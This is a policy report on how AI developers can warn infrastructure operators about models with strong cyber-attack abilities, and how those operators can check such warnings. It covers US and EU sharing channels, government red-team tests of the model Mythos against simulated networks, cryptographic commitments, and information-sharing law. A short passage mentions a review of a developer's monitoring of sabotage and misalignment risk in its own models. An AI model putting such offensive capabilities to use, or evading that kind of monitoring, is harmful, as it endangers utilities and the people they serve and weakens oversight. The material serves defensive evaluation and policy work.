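Officials had 60 days to design the framework for voluntary access, and a White House official told The Next Web that they met the deadline. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that the threshold for a covered model is classified. The framework itself is not classified, but according to Fortune (2026), the administration has no plans to release it. Companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, and a source told Fortune that only a handful attended.

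The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models it covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to bodies such as ENISA, which had only recently begun to test Mythos 5.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a list of trusted partners would show thieves where to look for the model. Instructions for becoming a partner would help an attacker much less, and operators don't know how to apply without them.

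#### What small operators get

The order gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities", among others, get cybersecurity tools and, where appropriate, covered models. This could eventually help the water utility more than a briefing would, but the order provides no new money for it. None of the four steps for covered models requires anyone to warn operators who are not trusted partners.

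### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The same order required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days. The White House announced it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that the Treasury manages it with help from CISA, the Defense Department and industry. An unnamed official told reporters that Gold Eagle would use Mythos and other closed models to look for flaws.

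Outside reports come in through VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, a website run by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The law firm Steptoe describes how a report moves through the system. Anyone can submit one, with or without a name. VINCE refers it to Gold Eagle, which decides how urgent it is and what to do about it. People who leave contact details can join the discussion with the software's maker and other researchers. VINCE then publicly lists the flaw and a suggested remedy.

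If the developer's model finds a flaw in the water utility's control software, the developer can report it this way without knowing that the utility exists. The coordinators would tell the small supplier about the flaw, and the supplier could start on a fix. The utility might hear nothing until the fix is ready.

According to the White House (2026), Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities when it launched. The announcement left out most of what an operator would need to know. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists several open questions:

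- which developers, software makers and operators will take part
- how Gold Eagle will choose the software it tests
- how long participants must keep findings to themselves, and whether a software maker may tell its customers in the meantime
- whether makers commit to writing fixes and operators to installing them

The length of the embargo matters most to operators that can rarely shut down their equipment, because they may have to run it with a published flaw until the next maintenance shutdown.

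Two weeks after the launch, another law firm, K&L Gates (2026), noted that the administration had not explained how companies could join or what would protect the information they submitted. It advised them to consider the legal consequences before sharing anything. Funding is also uncertain because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically asked Congress to fund a clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. By August, some experts thought the government's promises were overblown, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*.

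Even a well-run clearinghouse would probably struggle with a capability briefing. If a model can plan attacks on water plants, there is no single product to name in the report and no manufacturer to contact, so the model's developer would need another channel for it.

### Councils that meet in private

ISACs and clearinghouses mostly handle individual warnings. Government and industry also need somewhere to discuss what a warning means and agree on a response. For years the US held these discussions through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), where CISA, the FBI and intelligence agencies met operators of water, power and communications systems. The Department of Homeland Security closed it in 2025 under Secretary Kristi Noem. Operators felt blindsided, and many lost access to threat information they had relied on, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement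 council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*.

The department announced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in a notice scheduled for 1 July 2026. CISA manages it and appoints members from industry, trade associations, and state and local governments. It has four kinds of council: for the official infrastructure sectors, for threats that cross sectors (such as zero-days), for industry, and for regions. The cross-sector threat councils look like the best place to discuss a model such as Mythos, which can find flaws in software that many sectors use. No such council existed for more than a year, including the two months after the Mythos announcement.

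ANCHOR-CI is exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires groups that advise the government to hold open meetings and keep public records. The department also exempted CIPAC when it created that body in 2006, although CyberScoop describes the exemption as a key difference between the two. An operator will speak more freely about an unpatched pump controller if no reporter can attend, but outsiders cannot easily see whether AI companies or large operators are using closed meetings to shape rules in their own favour. Publishing the membership and general subject of each meeting would reduce that problem without revealing any weakness.

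On 4 October Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society groups. CISA had no visible part in it, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). A developer with an urgent warning might now reasonably call the NSA, the Treasury, CISA or the new task force. CISA already runs the councils where operators meet the government, so a warning that goes only to the task force could take longer to reach operators.

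### The dispute over an ISAC for AI

One way to simplify this would be to create a dedicated centre for AI warnings. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, called the plan "a pre-decisional memo" and knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He said officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had.

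IT-ISAC, the technology industry's information-sharing centre, thinks a separate centre for AI threats would unavoidably duplicate existing ones. It argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate centre for phishing or custom malware. Its members already discuss AI threats in dedicated groups. Each sector's centre knows how an attack would affect that sector, and the government can send these centres AI-related intelligence today.

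IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre could compete with it for members and attention, and it offers no figures on how quickly its members receive or use a warning. Its argument is still convincing for attacks that have already happened. GAO describes an attack in February 2026 in which someone with little skill used commercial AI services to break into devices with weak passwords. Any ISAC could tell its members to change their passwords and require a second proof of identity, and the advice would be the same if the attacker had not used AI.

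This argument is less convincing for capability briefings, because a water-industry analyst may know pumps thoroughly and still be unable to judge whether what an AI did in a developer's test would work against a real plant. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, told CyberScoop that perhaps "phishing is still phishing" when AI does it, or perhaps something about it is fundamentally different. If it is different, operators will need specialists in AI as well as in their own equipment.

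A new centre would not necessarily fill this gap. As Nextgov describes it, the AI-ISAC would share threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and incident reports related to AI systems, and a capability that nobody has used yet does not fit any of these categories. A small team that understands model tests and works for all the existing centres would probably be more useful. It could question the developer once, and each sector's analysts could then turn the answers into instructions for operators, who would not have to join or pay for anything new.

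### A channel between developers, and a European one

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, has a channel meant to carry information about capabilities. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities in their AI systems, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

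Such an agreement can help with the first step of the safety case. A developer that hears a competitor has found the same capability knows its lead is shorter than it thought, and can tell operators to hurry. But only developers receive the warning under the agreement. Google, Microsoft and Amazon can use it to protect their own software and cloud services, while the water utility depends on a member deciding to contact it. The agreement also doesn't cover companies outside the Forum, including the Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models.

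Europe relies more on legal duties. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers companies that sell software and connected devices. From 11 September 2026, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must alert a national response team and ENISA within 24 hours. The maker must send a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The national team normally passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, though it can delay this for security reasons. The maker must also inform affected users.

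The EU law sets deadlines and names recipients, which the US announcement of Gold Eagle did not. But the law's 24-hour reporting duty begins only once attackers are using a particular flaw, and it falls on the product's maker. A developer whose model can find hundreds of flaws in other companies' products therefore has nothing to report under that rule. The US and EU do cooperate on procedures. On 15 July, CISA and the NSA issued guidance on good practice with the British and Dutch cybersecurity centres and Japan's response team, according to Inside Privacy.

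## How recipients can check the claim

An operator that hears about a dangerous model usually has to take the developer's word for it, because the developer knows far more about the model than anyone else. The developer benefits from seeming to have built something powerful and from seeming responsible enough to withhold it. In a private briefing, it also chooses which tests to show, and the audience may not be allowed to discuss them with an outside expert.

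Sceptics raised this problem as soon as Anthropic announced Mythos. One of them, quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, complained, "Oh, we have this powerful model, but you can't evaluate it yourself." The same person believed some of the results but wanted to know the test conditions and how much people had helped. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) objects that a single company was deciding which infrastructure to defend first, although other people would be harmed by its mistakes.

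### How far a warning should change someone's mind

Suppose a security manager starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a developer's new model is a real leap. A developer with a real leap announces one with probability 0.95. A developer without one still does so with probability 0.5, because it has misread its own tests or wants attention. These numbers are invented. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an announced leap is real:

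(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.50) = 0.19 / 0.59 ≈ 32%

The manager then learns the result of an independent test that is right nine times in ten, whether or not the leap is real. The effect is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary models:

| What the manager knows | Real leaps | Others | Chance that the leap is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The developer announced a leap | 190 | 400 | 32% |
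| The test then confirmed it | 171 | 40 | 81% |
| The test then contradicted it | 19 | 360 | 5% |

The announcement should change the manager's estimate only a little, because developers that haven't made a leap often announce one too. The test matters much more, but only if it rarely confirms false claims. If it confirmed half of them, the 81% would drop to 46%. A second test adds less than the first if both use the same tasks or the same data from the developer.

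A developer can make its announcement more credible by doing something that would be expensive if the claim were false. Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale and offered up to $100 million in free usage. If only one in five developers without a leap in capability would do the same, the announcement alone would raise the chance that the leap is real to 54%. If holding a model back is good advertising, as a sceptic could argue, the chance is closer to 32%.

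Even 32% may be enough to justify changing default passwords, which takes little effort, but probably not closing a treatment plant early.

### Tests by government institutes

A government institute with access to a model can choose its own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

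Those tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also built simulated networks in which an attacker must complete a long chain of steps. One, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from the first look around a company's network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. This supports Anthropic's claim of an advance, though the gap looks much smaller than in the company's Firefox test, where the result was 181 exploits to two. The tests measure different skills, so a recipient who saw only one of them would get a distorted picture.

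The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no defenders watching and lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. This makes the result somewhat less worrying for a bank with a round-the-clock security team than for a water utility with one security employee, whose network may be more like the simulated ones.

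#### Which version was tested

Mythos failed to complete AISI's other network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network and was never really tested on the industrial part, so AISI warned against concluding from this failure that plant equipment was safe.

In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Project Glasswing partners had been using this stronger version since 7 April, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). AISI's first results therefore understated the capabilities the partners already had, and Australia's cyber agency drew on those results for its advice of 30 April. The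 water utility should still check the barrier between its office computers and its plant equipment first, but it should not assume that the barrier will hold.

Results also go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened its estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. Over six months, capabilities would grow by a factor of about 1.7 at the first rate and about 2.4 at the second. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, though AISI did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

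#### Testing in the United States

In the US, the obvious candidates for the same job are the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Both can draw on expertise that a utility lacks, and the NSA can compare a model's abilities with what it knows about real attackers. But the benchmark it uses to designate covered frontier models is classified. An operator might learn that a model passed the threshold without learning whether the tests involved anything like a pump controller. The operator would have to trust the agency instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the agency has no reason to exaggerate or play down the danger. A short public summary, like AISI's, would let operators judge how closely the tests resembled their own systems.

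### Reviews by outsiders

People without access to a model can still check claims about it against public evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this for Mythos in June 2026. Anthropic had announced that Mythos could both find flaws and exploit them. Epoch AI assessed the two abilities separately and reached a different conclusion about each.

For exploitation, the researchers combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. They estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). According to the review, some people had seen little difference between the two models because they had looked at results for the weaker early version of Mythos, or at benchmarks on which both models were already close to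 the maximum score.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The researchers looked at 21 notable organisations, where recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Mythos may have been much better at finding them. But people may also have been spending much more on the search, since Glasswing paid for a great deal of it, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money.

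Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it did better than the earlier tools. This is weak evidence about neglected software, such as the control programs in a water plant, because curl is a single project with few flaws left to find. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at distinguishing serious flaws from minor ones.

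Evidence that a developer exaggerated its lead can also mean that operators have less time to prepare. The security company AISLE reported that small, public models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. Recognising a flaw after someone else has published it is probably easier than finding it first. But if AISLE is right, Anthropic's lead was smaller than it seemed, and attackers could already do part of what Anthropic was warning about.

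Epoch AI's method has two weaknesses. Much of the public evidence came from Anthropic and its partners, and one of the four benchmarks behind most of Mythos's jump was Anthropic's own. The second weakness is timing, since the review came out on 11 June, two days after Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. It could help operators decide how seriously to take the next warning, but it came too late for them to use the head start from this one.

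#### Reading the confidential version

A reviewer can also read the developer's confidential evidence and publish a verdict. In March, METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR published two versions of its review and explained how it did the review and how the versions differed.

METR's October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. But METR also saw examples withheld from the public, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

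The same method would suit a capability briefing, although neither review was about hacking ability. An ISAC could ask a reviewer to read the developer's complete test records, including failed attempts, and to tell the ISAC's members in one page whether the records support the warning. The members would have to trust the reviewer, who would see only what the developer handed over. The reviewer would therefore be much more useful if allowed to ask for more material and to tell readers when the developer refuses.

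### Proving a finding without revealing it

Finding an unpatched software flaw is good evidence of a model's ability, because the model cannot have learned about the flaw from its training data. However, publishing the details would help attackers. Developers can safely publish details of a patched flaw, but this is weaker evidence because the model may have read about it.

Carlini and colleagues used both kinds. For the safe kind, they gave Mythos 100 known flaws in the Linux operating system from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to write a working attack succeeded. They published two of the attacks in enough detail for experts to follow. They also reported that Mythos had referred to other people's published solutions in a few cases, so these results alone cannot show what it would do with a new flaw.

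#### Cryptographic commitments

For the unpatched flaws, Anthropic used cryptographic commitments. A commitment lets someone prove later that they had a document on a certain date, without showing it to anyone at the time. It works as follows:

1. The developer writes a report on the flaw.
2. It runs the report through a hash function, a public formula that turns any document into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter produces a completely different string.
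3. It publishes the string, called a hash. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the report.
4. When secrecy is no longer needed, the developer publishes the report.
5. Anyone can run the report through the same function and check that the hash matches.

A match means that the developer had exactly this report when it published the hash, because finding another document with the same hash is practically impossible. The report also has to be hard to guess. If it contained only a product's name, an attacker could hash a thousand product names and look for the match. Adding a long random string to the report prevents this.

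On 7 April Anthropic published 15 such hashes for flaws and attacks found with Mythos. They covered web browsers, Linux, cryptography software and a way past a smartphone's lock screen, among other things. The company promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, so documents on flaws it had reported by 7 April were due by 20 August.

The hashes did little to help a bank that had to decide in April whether to believe the warning. As Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote, a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, and the file could be empty. A commitment makes bluffing riskier, because people will notice if the developer never publishes the document or publishes something trivial, but the recipient still has to wait months to find out.

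#### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic later expanded the idea into a public ledger. By 2 November it held 7,349 commitments for flaws found by Mythos and other Claude models, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). Once a flaw's disclosure period ends, anyone can download the underlying file and check its hash. Each file includes the flaw's location, the steps to reproduce it and a separate hash of the sample attack (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

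The list does not identify the model that found the flaw, so a matching hash does not show whether Mythos, an older Claude model or a person found it, or how much the work cost. An operator would need these facts to judge a claim about a model's abilities.

Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. To prove when a hash appeared, outsiders need a copy of the page saved at the time, for example in a web archive.

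The ledger is more trustworthy because Anthropic never removes a hash and marks the findings it withdraws. Otherwise, a developer could commit to a hundred guesses and later publish only the ten that turned out right. In November the company lowered three of its totals, mainly because many reported findings were duplicates of its own.

A commitment is also of little use unless the developer publishes as promised. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity reported that about three weeks after the ledger's launch, ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without being revealed and 168 more would reach it within a month. The dashboard had listed the same 27 fixed flaws since it opened. By November Anthropic had added dozens more, including a FreeBSD flaw that Garrity had noted was missing. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but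 anyone could confirm the count from the public page, which is the main advantage of a ledger.

The dashboard contains better evidence than the hashes. Security firms hired by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% as real, though the confirmed findings include flaws that others had already reported and some that maintainers were unlikely to fix. Software maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. A patch is stronger evidence than a hired firm's opinion, because maintainers have no stake in Anthropic's reputation and little time to spend on false reports. Patches take a long time to write, so an unpatched report may still be correct.

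A developer could use a commitment in a capability briefing too. On the day it briefs the water utility, it could publish a hash of its full test records and its estimate of when attackers will catch up. The utility would be no better informed that day, but a year later everyone could see whether the briefing had matched the records and how accurate the estimate was, and would know how much to trust the developer's next briefing.

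#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the wait. It shows that a precisely stated claim is true without revealing why.

A public program could take an attack as its input, run it on a copy of a pump controller's software and output "yes" if the attacker gains control. The developer would run the program on its secret attack and produce a mathematical proof that the program ran correctly and output "yes". The recipient could check the proof without seeing the attack. A developer with no working attack would have practically no chance of producing a proof that passes.

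In the spring of 2026, a team at Google used this method to prove that it had a smaller quantum circuit, meaning a more efficient set of steps for a quantum computer, for attacking the kind of cryptography that protects Bitcoin. The team did not publish the circuit. An unsigned post on the blog extrasmall0 suggests that such proofs could become the normal way to announce dangerous results, but that they provide "time, not safety". The post cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that other groups will find a smaller circuit once they know one exists.

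The same risk applies to software. Attackers could learn which controller to study from a proof that someone can take it over, so the developer would probably show the proof only to the controller's maker and a few operators.

A proof of this kind also would not show that an AI found the attack or that it could find another. To prove a model's score on a whole set of tests, the developer would have to prove that it had run the model correctly at every step, which would probably take far too much computation for a large model. For now, zero-knowledge proofs are better suited to confirming a single dangerous result than a general capability.

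### The lattice results of November 2026

Mathematical results are the easiest AI claims to check, because checking a proof doesn't require the model. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how the company's researchers used Mythos to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic could publish both attacks because neither affected any system in use.

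On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography that came closer to real systems. Lattice cryptography hides secrets in problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Engineers developed it to resist quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST has based two of its new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on it. Anthropic used unreleased Claude models for the work, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). The Record reported that one of the four papers described a new attack, while the other three supported the security of some kinds of lattice systems.

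The proofs are written in Lean, a programming language, and a computer has checked every logical step. This check establishes that the theorems follow from their definitions, regardless of who wrote them and why. People still have to work out what the theorems mean for the encryption that a bank or power company uses.

Anthropic asked outside experts to check the claim before publication. On 16 November it shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out two weeks later, on the same day as the papers. CIRG's website lists 21 cryptographers, most of them at universities, who serve in a personal capacity.

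The group found that the attack does not break the NIST standards. It needs a large quantum computer and, against the standards as they are, vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. But it changes how quickly security grows as the systems get bigger. The new attack takes quasi-polynomial time, which is far less than exponential time for large enough problems.

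An attack can be a theoretical advance and still be useless in practice. Suppose the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, and the new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)⁴. At n = 1,024, the old attack takes 2¹⁰²⁴ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The two are equal at n = 65,536, and beyond that size the new attack soon takes far fewer steps. If real systems are all well below that size, the new attack doesn't threaten any of them until someone improves it.

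CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements soon, but did not know whether they would make the standards easier to break. It still recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the systems now in use. It advised choosing the highest security level that each application can support, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly.

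Others reached similar conclusions. Ryan (2026) wrote in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. On 3 December, NIST said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

An operator's security chief could get a clear answer within three days of publication, without having to trust Anthropic, because the company published everything. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI gave no details of the separate cryptographic weaknesses they announced on 5 December. The lattice papers prove that the results are correct, but they are only partial evidence of what the model can do, because they cannot show how much human guidance it received or how many other problems it failed to solve.

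### How a claim changes as people repeat it

Most people who have to act on a capability briefing will hear about it second-hand, and the claim can change as people repeat it. Senator Mark Warner said Mythos had broken into almost all classified systems within hours. An official gave the Associated Press a much narrower account, in which the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean that it had exploited them.

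The two accounts agree on little besides the speed. In the other account, the official's "identified" had become "broken into", and "certain vulnerabilities" had become almost all classified systems. The official's version fits the published tests better. In AISI's simulation, even the stronger version of Mythos took full control of an undefended company network in only 6 of 10 attempts. But an official has a reason to play down weaknesses in government systems, and outsiders cannot settle the matter because the systems are classified.

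Finding a flaw is very different from exploiting it in practice. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger from another computer. After several thousand scans, it had not successfully exploited any of them remotely, because Linux has further layers of protection. It succeeded only with attacks that start from an account on the same machine. The summary "Mythos can hack Linux" would be partly right, but it would mislead an operator worried mainly about attacks from the internet.

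Written evidence can lose its qualifications in the same way. The 181 Firefox exploits worked in a test setup that imitated part of the browser but left out its sandbox, the barrier that stops a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Anthropic disclosed this in a footnote. A bank's chief executive who hears only the number may conclude that Mythos can take over any computer running Firefox.

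Before taking a claim to the board, the water utility's security manager could ask the developer a few questions:

- Did the model only find the flaw, or did it also carry out the attack?
- Which version of the model was it, and can anyone outside the company use that version now?
- Which defences were switched on, and was anybody watching for an attack?
- How much did people help, and how many attempts failed?
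- Who apart from the developer has seen the full results?

The manager should ask for the answers in writing and give the board that text, rather than a summary from memory.

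## Legal protection and liability

When a utility's security manager asks an AI developer to put its answers in writing, lawyers on both sides may object. The developer's lawyers will worry that the document could reach a competitor, a journalist or a court, while the utility's will worry that it shows what the utility knew and when. US law addresses the developer's concerns better than the utility's.

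### The 2015 sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share two kinds of information with each other or with the government. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) sets out both kinds.

A "cyber threat indicator" is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of several things, including a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one, an attacker's scouting of a system, and the harm an incident caused or could cause. The definition also covers "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", unless another law forbids its disclosure. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised attempt to harm it.

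A "defensive measure" is anything applied to an information system that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. The term covers closing an unused port but not breaking into the attacker's computer.

The sharer must act for a cybersecurity purpose and protect the information from unauthorised access. DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) explains that the sharer must also remove any personal details it knows are not directly related to the threat.

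#### Lawsuits

The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits against private entities for sharing or receiving an indicator under these conditions. A developer can therefore send details of a flaw in a pump controller to the controller's maker, an ISAC or the water utility. A city-owned utility has the same protection because the law treats a local government that supplies water as a private entity.

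Liability protection is narrower when a developer shares information with the federal government. For the protection to apply, the information has to go through the channel run by DHS, which includes Automated Indicator Sharing, a web form and email to CISA. The exceptions are follow-up communications about an indicator the company has already shared and a regulated company's communications with its own federal regulator.

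A developer that reports a flaw to the NSA first is not protected from lawsuits, even if the NSA forwards the report to DHS immediately. This is awkward because the NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models under the June 2026 order. DHS and DOJ also do not include spoken briefings in their list of sharing methods. A cautious developer could email its findings to CISA before a briefing, so that the briefing counts as a follow-up.

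#### The other shields

The remaining protections do not depend on which agency the developer tells:

- **Antitrust.** Companies may exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help each other deal with threats, without breaking antitrust law.
- **Public records.** Federal agencies must withhold the information from the public "without discretion", according to the U.S. Code, and state and local records laws do not apply to it.
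- **Regulation.** Governments may not use the information to regulate or punish a company's lawful activities, though it can inform new cybersecurity rules.
- **Secrets.** A company that shares information with the federal government keeps its trade-secret protection and any legal privilege.

The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* section excludes exchanges of information about "future competitive planning" from the antitrust exemption. Two developers could compare the attack methods their models have found, but their legal position would be weaker if they shared the models' planned release dates. This limit matters for capability briefings because those dates would help developers estimate how much time defenders have left.

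The public-records exemption leaves officials no discretion to release protected information, but they can still release it by accident. DHS mistakenly released 840 pages on the Aurora test in response to a request about a different subject.

### Applying the definitions to a briefing

| Item | Does the law cover it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A named vulnerability in a controller | Almost certainly | The definition of an indicator expressly includes security vulnerabilities |
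| A video of a model attacking a stand-in plant | Probably in part | The attack method qualifies, but other material in the video may not |
| A bare statement that a model can find flaws | Probably not | It does not identify a vulnerability, a method or an attack |

One example in the guidance is a researcher who shares a technique for gaining unauthorised access to an industrial control system.

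The closest comparison for the video is a hacked computer's hard drive. DHS and DOJ advise that a company may share indicators taken from the drive, but that the law may not cover sharing its entire contents. By the same reasoning, a developer should separate the footage of the attack from the product tour and pricing slides. The law can also cover background that viewers need to understand the method.

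A bare statement that a model has some ability is harder to fit within the existing definitions, though a developer could argue that the ability is an "attribute" of the attacks people will carry out with it. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he thinks the definitions could cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but that he also wants Congress to update them.

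The argument against coverage seems stronger. The law defines a threat as an action, and a model that nobody has misused has not been involved in one. According to the guidance, which is not legally binding, Congress had in mind the technical data that security teams commonly use. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the law does not specifically address AI.

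The law gives the strongest protection to the details that would do the most damage if leaked, and the weakest to the vague warnings that developers find easiest to give. A developer can strengthen its legal position by adding specific defensive measures, which qualify for protection separately.

A warning that the law does not cover is still legal, and if it names no product, few people would have a reason to sue. Losing the public-records exemption is probably the bigger concern, because an agency's notes on an unreleased model would interest competitors and reporters. The Freedom of Information Act has an older exemption for confidential commercial information that might cover the notes, but the developer would be less certain of protection.

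### A law that keeps expiring

Congress originally passed the 2015 sharing law for ten years. It has since renewed it for only a few months at a time:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The law expired |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | It expired again |
| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signed a renewal to 30 September 2026 |
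| September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 |

Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* gives the dates for the first revival, and DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) gives those for the latest extension. The February renewal applied retroactively from the first expiry, according to a law firm's note, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (CISA 2015 is a common short name for the law). The Mythos briefings of spring 2026 all took place while the law was in force.

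Information that a company shared before a lapse stays protected. Information it shares during a lapse is protected only if Congress later restores the law's protection retroactively, which the company's lawyers cannot count on. Mayer Brown (2025) warned during the first lapse that losing the lawsuit, antitrust, public-records and regulatory protections might discourage sharing.

The evidence so far suggests that the lapses had a modest effect. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. That would matter for capability briefings, because AI developers and small operators are often new to these arrangements. The Congressional Research Service warns that without the law, private exchanges of information, and even the market for outside cybersecurity services,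 could collapse. No such collapse happened in either lapse, but the first lasted about six weeks and the second only a few days.

Most people involved want a long renewal, but Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, is the obstacle. He wants to add a ban on government pressure on social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is largely about past conduct at the agency CISA. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the agency with the law. Trump administration officials have asked for a renewal without such conditions.

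In early November, 35 business groups asked Congress to include a ten-year renewal of the information-sharing law in the annual defence bill. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the bill includes a ten-year renewal but the Senate version does not. The groups argued that AI had made renewal more urgent by shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. As of 23 November, the law was still due to expire on 11 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The defence bill sometimes passes only in the new year, so the law could lapse again even if Congress agrees to renew it.

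### The 2002 Act and private contracts

The older Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 fits a general warning better. It protects non-public information related to the security of critical infrastructure, which it defines to include "potential" computer-based attacks and any estimate of how well a system could resist them. A developer's statement that its model could take over water-treatment software seems to qualify, even if the developer names no flaw. The 2002 Act also has no expiry date.

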